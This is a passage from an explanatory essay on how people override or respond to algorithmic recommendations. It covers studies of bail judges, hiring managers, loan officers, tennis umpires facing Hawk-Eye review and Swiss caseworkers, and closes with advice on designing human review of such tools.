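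Their 2024 paper tests a related idea in an online experiment, in which each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with advice from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that people follow advice only when they are uncertain. Participants who used it did better than people without advice and better than any of the algorithms alone. No employer could blame participants for a bad hire, so the experiment is better evidence about which decisions advice should target than about how to reduce the fear of blame.

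### What overrides add

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, one of the first to adopt a risk tool. The judges often overrode the tool's recommendations, for both low-risk and high-risk defendants. The paper compares the misconduct rate among the defendants each judge released with the rate that would have resulted if the algorithm had released the same share. As in the comparison of doctors at equal treatment rates, any gap reflects how well the judge ranks defendants, not where the judge sets the threshold.

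On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. Because of the selective labels problem, these figures are partly estimated from the records of more lenient judges.

The best judges were similar to the others in experience, politics and demographics, so a court couldn't have identified them by those traits, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the facts in the file in much the same way but differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the best judges gave more importance to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the others gave more to demographic factors such as race.

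The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime. Angelova and colleagues treat this as overreaction to an uninformative event. Albright points out that fear of blame could also explain it, because a shocking crime draws attention to lenient judges.

Overrides also seem to do harm in hiring. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that recruit for low-skilled service jobs. The typical worker stayed only 99 days, and the firms paid for training in the first several weeks, so they had a strong reason to hire people who would stay. They adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, and workers hired with its help stayed substantially longer.

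The 445 hiring managers could ignore the ratings. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner, even compared with managers whose applicants had similar test scores. In the firms that recorded hourly output, the researchers found no sign that exceptions brought in more productive workers.

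These managers probably didn't supervise the people they hired, so a bad choice may have had little effect on them. But they may also have misjudged who would stay, and the study can't separate the two explanations. The data also don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants had all turned the job down would appear to have ignored the test. And the firms didn't assign discretion at random, and some managers may have made exceptions because their green applicants were unusually weak.

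Overrides can improve decisions when people choose them well. In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment with loan officers who used an accurate algorithm. Officers who could see the main reasons for its recommendations didn't disagree with it much more often, but their disagreements were more useful, especially when the reasons seemed to contradict one another. They refused fewer good applicants without approving significantly more bad ones, though too much disagreement made decisions worse.

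### Umpires whom a machine can correct

A machine can also check a decision after a human has made it. Since 2006, players at many professional tennis tournaments have been able to challenge an official's call that a ball landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a camera system with an average error of 3.6 millimetres, then settles the call on a large screen. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024) compared officials' first calls in 589 men's matches with the challenge system and 109 without it. Hawk-Eye recorded where the balls landed in both groups of matches, so the researchers could count every mistake, including those no player challenged.

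The two kinds of mistake have different consequences for officials. When Hawk-Eye reverses an "in" call during a rally, the point is over because the ball was out. A wrong "out" call has already stopped play, so the umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and either decision may anger one of the players.

Once players could challenge calls, officials called more of the closest balls in. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres out, wrong "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from a base of about 25%. Among balls that landed up to 20 millimetres in, wrong "out" calls fell by 4.1 points. After a public reversal during a match, officials also shifted their calls away from the kind of mistake Hawk-Eye had just exposed, and the shift was larger after a wrong "out" call.

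Almog and colleagues found no evidence overall that people take less care when a machine can correct them. Mistakes within 100 millimetres of the line fell by 1.1 points, which could be chance, but mistakes on the very closest serves rose by 7.3 points.

The table shows how many wrong calls remained for every 100 balls that landed within 100 millimetres of the line. Its middle row applies the actual correction rates to the mistakes officials made before players could challenge.

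| | Wrong "in" calls | Wrong "out" calls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No challenges | 5.6 | 8.3 | 13.9 |
| Challenges, if officials had not changed | 3.7 | 6.5 | 10.2 |
| Challenges, with officials' actual calls | 4.1 | 4.9 | 9.0 |

If both mistakes are equally bad, Hawk-Eye's benefit was about 32% larger than a forecast that ignored the officials' response would have predicted. If a wrong "in" call is more than about four times as bad as a wrong "out" call, that forecast would have overstated the benefit. A hospital or court that plans to let software check its staff faces the same uncertainty. It can't use their current mistakes to predict the benefit, because staff may start avoiding whichever mistake is more embarrassing to have reversed.

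Tournaments didn't adopt Hawk-Eye at random. When the researchers looked only at events they observed both with and without challenges, the shift was about 30% smaller and could have been due to chance. They also can't tell whether officials were responding to the machine in particular or would have reacted the same way to any fast, public review.

### Caseworkers and the easy cases

A prediction can also become a standard for judging the person who receives it. In Arni and Körtner (2026), *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, caseworkers at public employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg received predictions of how long newly registered people would be out of work. The offices wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. The experiment covered 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers, and each caseworker saw the prediction for a random half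 of their cases.

The caseworkers did the opposite of what the offices wanted. When the algorithm predicted a short spell without work, they became more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month. These job seekers found work faster than similar people whose predictions the caseworkers hadn't seen, and their later earnings were no lower. Job seekers with a long predicted spell didn't find work any faster when caseworkers saw the prediction.

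The tendency of workers judged by results to favour easy cases doesn't explain this by itself. When caseworkers saw no prediction, they didn't arrange more early meetings for people they personally expected to find work quickly.

Arni and Körtner's explanation is that a supervisor can use the prediction to judge how hard a case should have been. Suppose two people each take 150 days to find work, and the algorithm had predicted 60 days for one and 300 for the other. The caseworker appears to have failed with the first person and succeeded with the second. A caseworker who wants to avoid blame will therefore work hardest on people with short predictions, at least when the predicted time seems achievable. Meetings did increase most when the caseworker also expected a short spell of unemployment.

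The algorithm may have given judges an excuse in Kentucky but removed one in Fribourg. However, Arni and Körtner's model assumes that supervisors look at the predictions, which the experiment didn't test. An office could test this by hiding the predictions from some supervisors. The Fribourg algorithm was also very inaccurate. Its predictions explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own guesses explained 3.3%.

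### A reason to keep some discretion

*Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to leave a few decisions to people, even if most people's overrides do harm and an organisation might prefer a fixed rule with no human involved. The model covers decisions that depend on a report from someone with an interest in the result, such as a business owner who wants as large a loan as possible whether the business is strong or weak.

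Under a fixed rule, owners know in advance what each report will earn them. If saying "strong" earns more, every owner says it. If both reports earn the same, owners have no reason to tell the truth. In the worst case, the lender learns nothing and does no better than if it had never asked.

Now suppose that a random half of the applications go to a loan officer, who works out what each report really implies. In Iakovlev's simplest example, the rule lends the maximum (1) to anyone who reports "strong" and nothing (0) to anyone who reports "weak". Owners will use both reports only if both earn the same on average, so the officer has to do the reverse of the rule:

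½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0 + ½ × 1

The left side is what an owner gets by saying "strong", and the right side is what an owner gets by saying "weak". A sensible officer would lend the maximum to owners who say "weak" only if all of them were strong. The officer can therefore learn the truth from the reports, since strong owners say "weak" and weak owners say "strong".

No lender would copy this example, because under its rule, loans go to exactly the wrong businesses. In the best design Iakovlev finds, the rule decides most cases and makes good use of the reports, while occasional human decisions keep the reports informative. Comparing only the accuracy of humans and algorithms would miss this benefit.

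The result leaves out the possibility that every owner sends the same report, which none of these designs can rule out. It also assumes that the officer and the lender want the same thing. An officer on a volume bonus might lend the maximum whatever the owner said. Saying "strong" would then always pay more, and the lender would again learn nothing from the reports.

### Designing the human's part

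An organisation that keeps a human in charge has to decide what to show that person. A score without a recommendation lets the human set the threshold, which suits a well-motivated judge who knows things the algorithm doesn't. But a score alone does nothing to reduce a judge's fear of headlines. A recommendation may, but it also gives power to whoever writes it. Kentucky's legislature has to answer to voters, whereas a claims company that keeps a share of the savings would have reason to recommend more refusals. Giving no recommendation in borderline cases lets judges use what they know, but it also leaves them with all the blame, so they may detain most of those people.

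Someone also has to answer for overrides, because otherwise staff can make careless exceptions or favour people they like. But suppose a hospital investigates every override that turns out badly and never investigates a doctor for following the software. A doctor who is 60% sure that a recommendation is wrong has a 40% chance of an inquiry after overriding it and no chance after following it, so a doctor who wants to avoid an inquiry will follow it. Reviewing a random sample of followed recommendations as well would make blind agreement riskier for doctors.

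Reviewing only the cases that visibly go wrong would encourage judges to detain more people, because needless detentions stay hidden. A better method is to compare each judge's whole record with the algorithm's at the same release rate, then give more freedom to judges who do better. With too few cases, luck will decide who qualifies. Some judges may also stop making useful overrides to protect their records. Asking for written reasons helps only if someone reads them, because otherwise staff soon learn which stock phrase will do.

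Managers must also decide whether to use the algorithm's predictions when they appraise staff. Keeping the predictions from supervisors gives caseworkers one less reason to favour easy cases, but makes it harder to tell a caseworker with difficult clients from one who neglects clients.

An agency can test these arrangements by assigning them to cases at random, as the Wisconsin court did with its risk score, and counting the mistakes that people and software make together under each one. A short trial could mislead, because people may take time to adapt. After challenges began in tennis, the share of very close balls that officials called "in" kept rising by about 0.6 percentage points a month.
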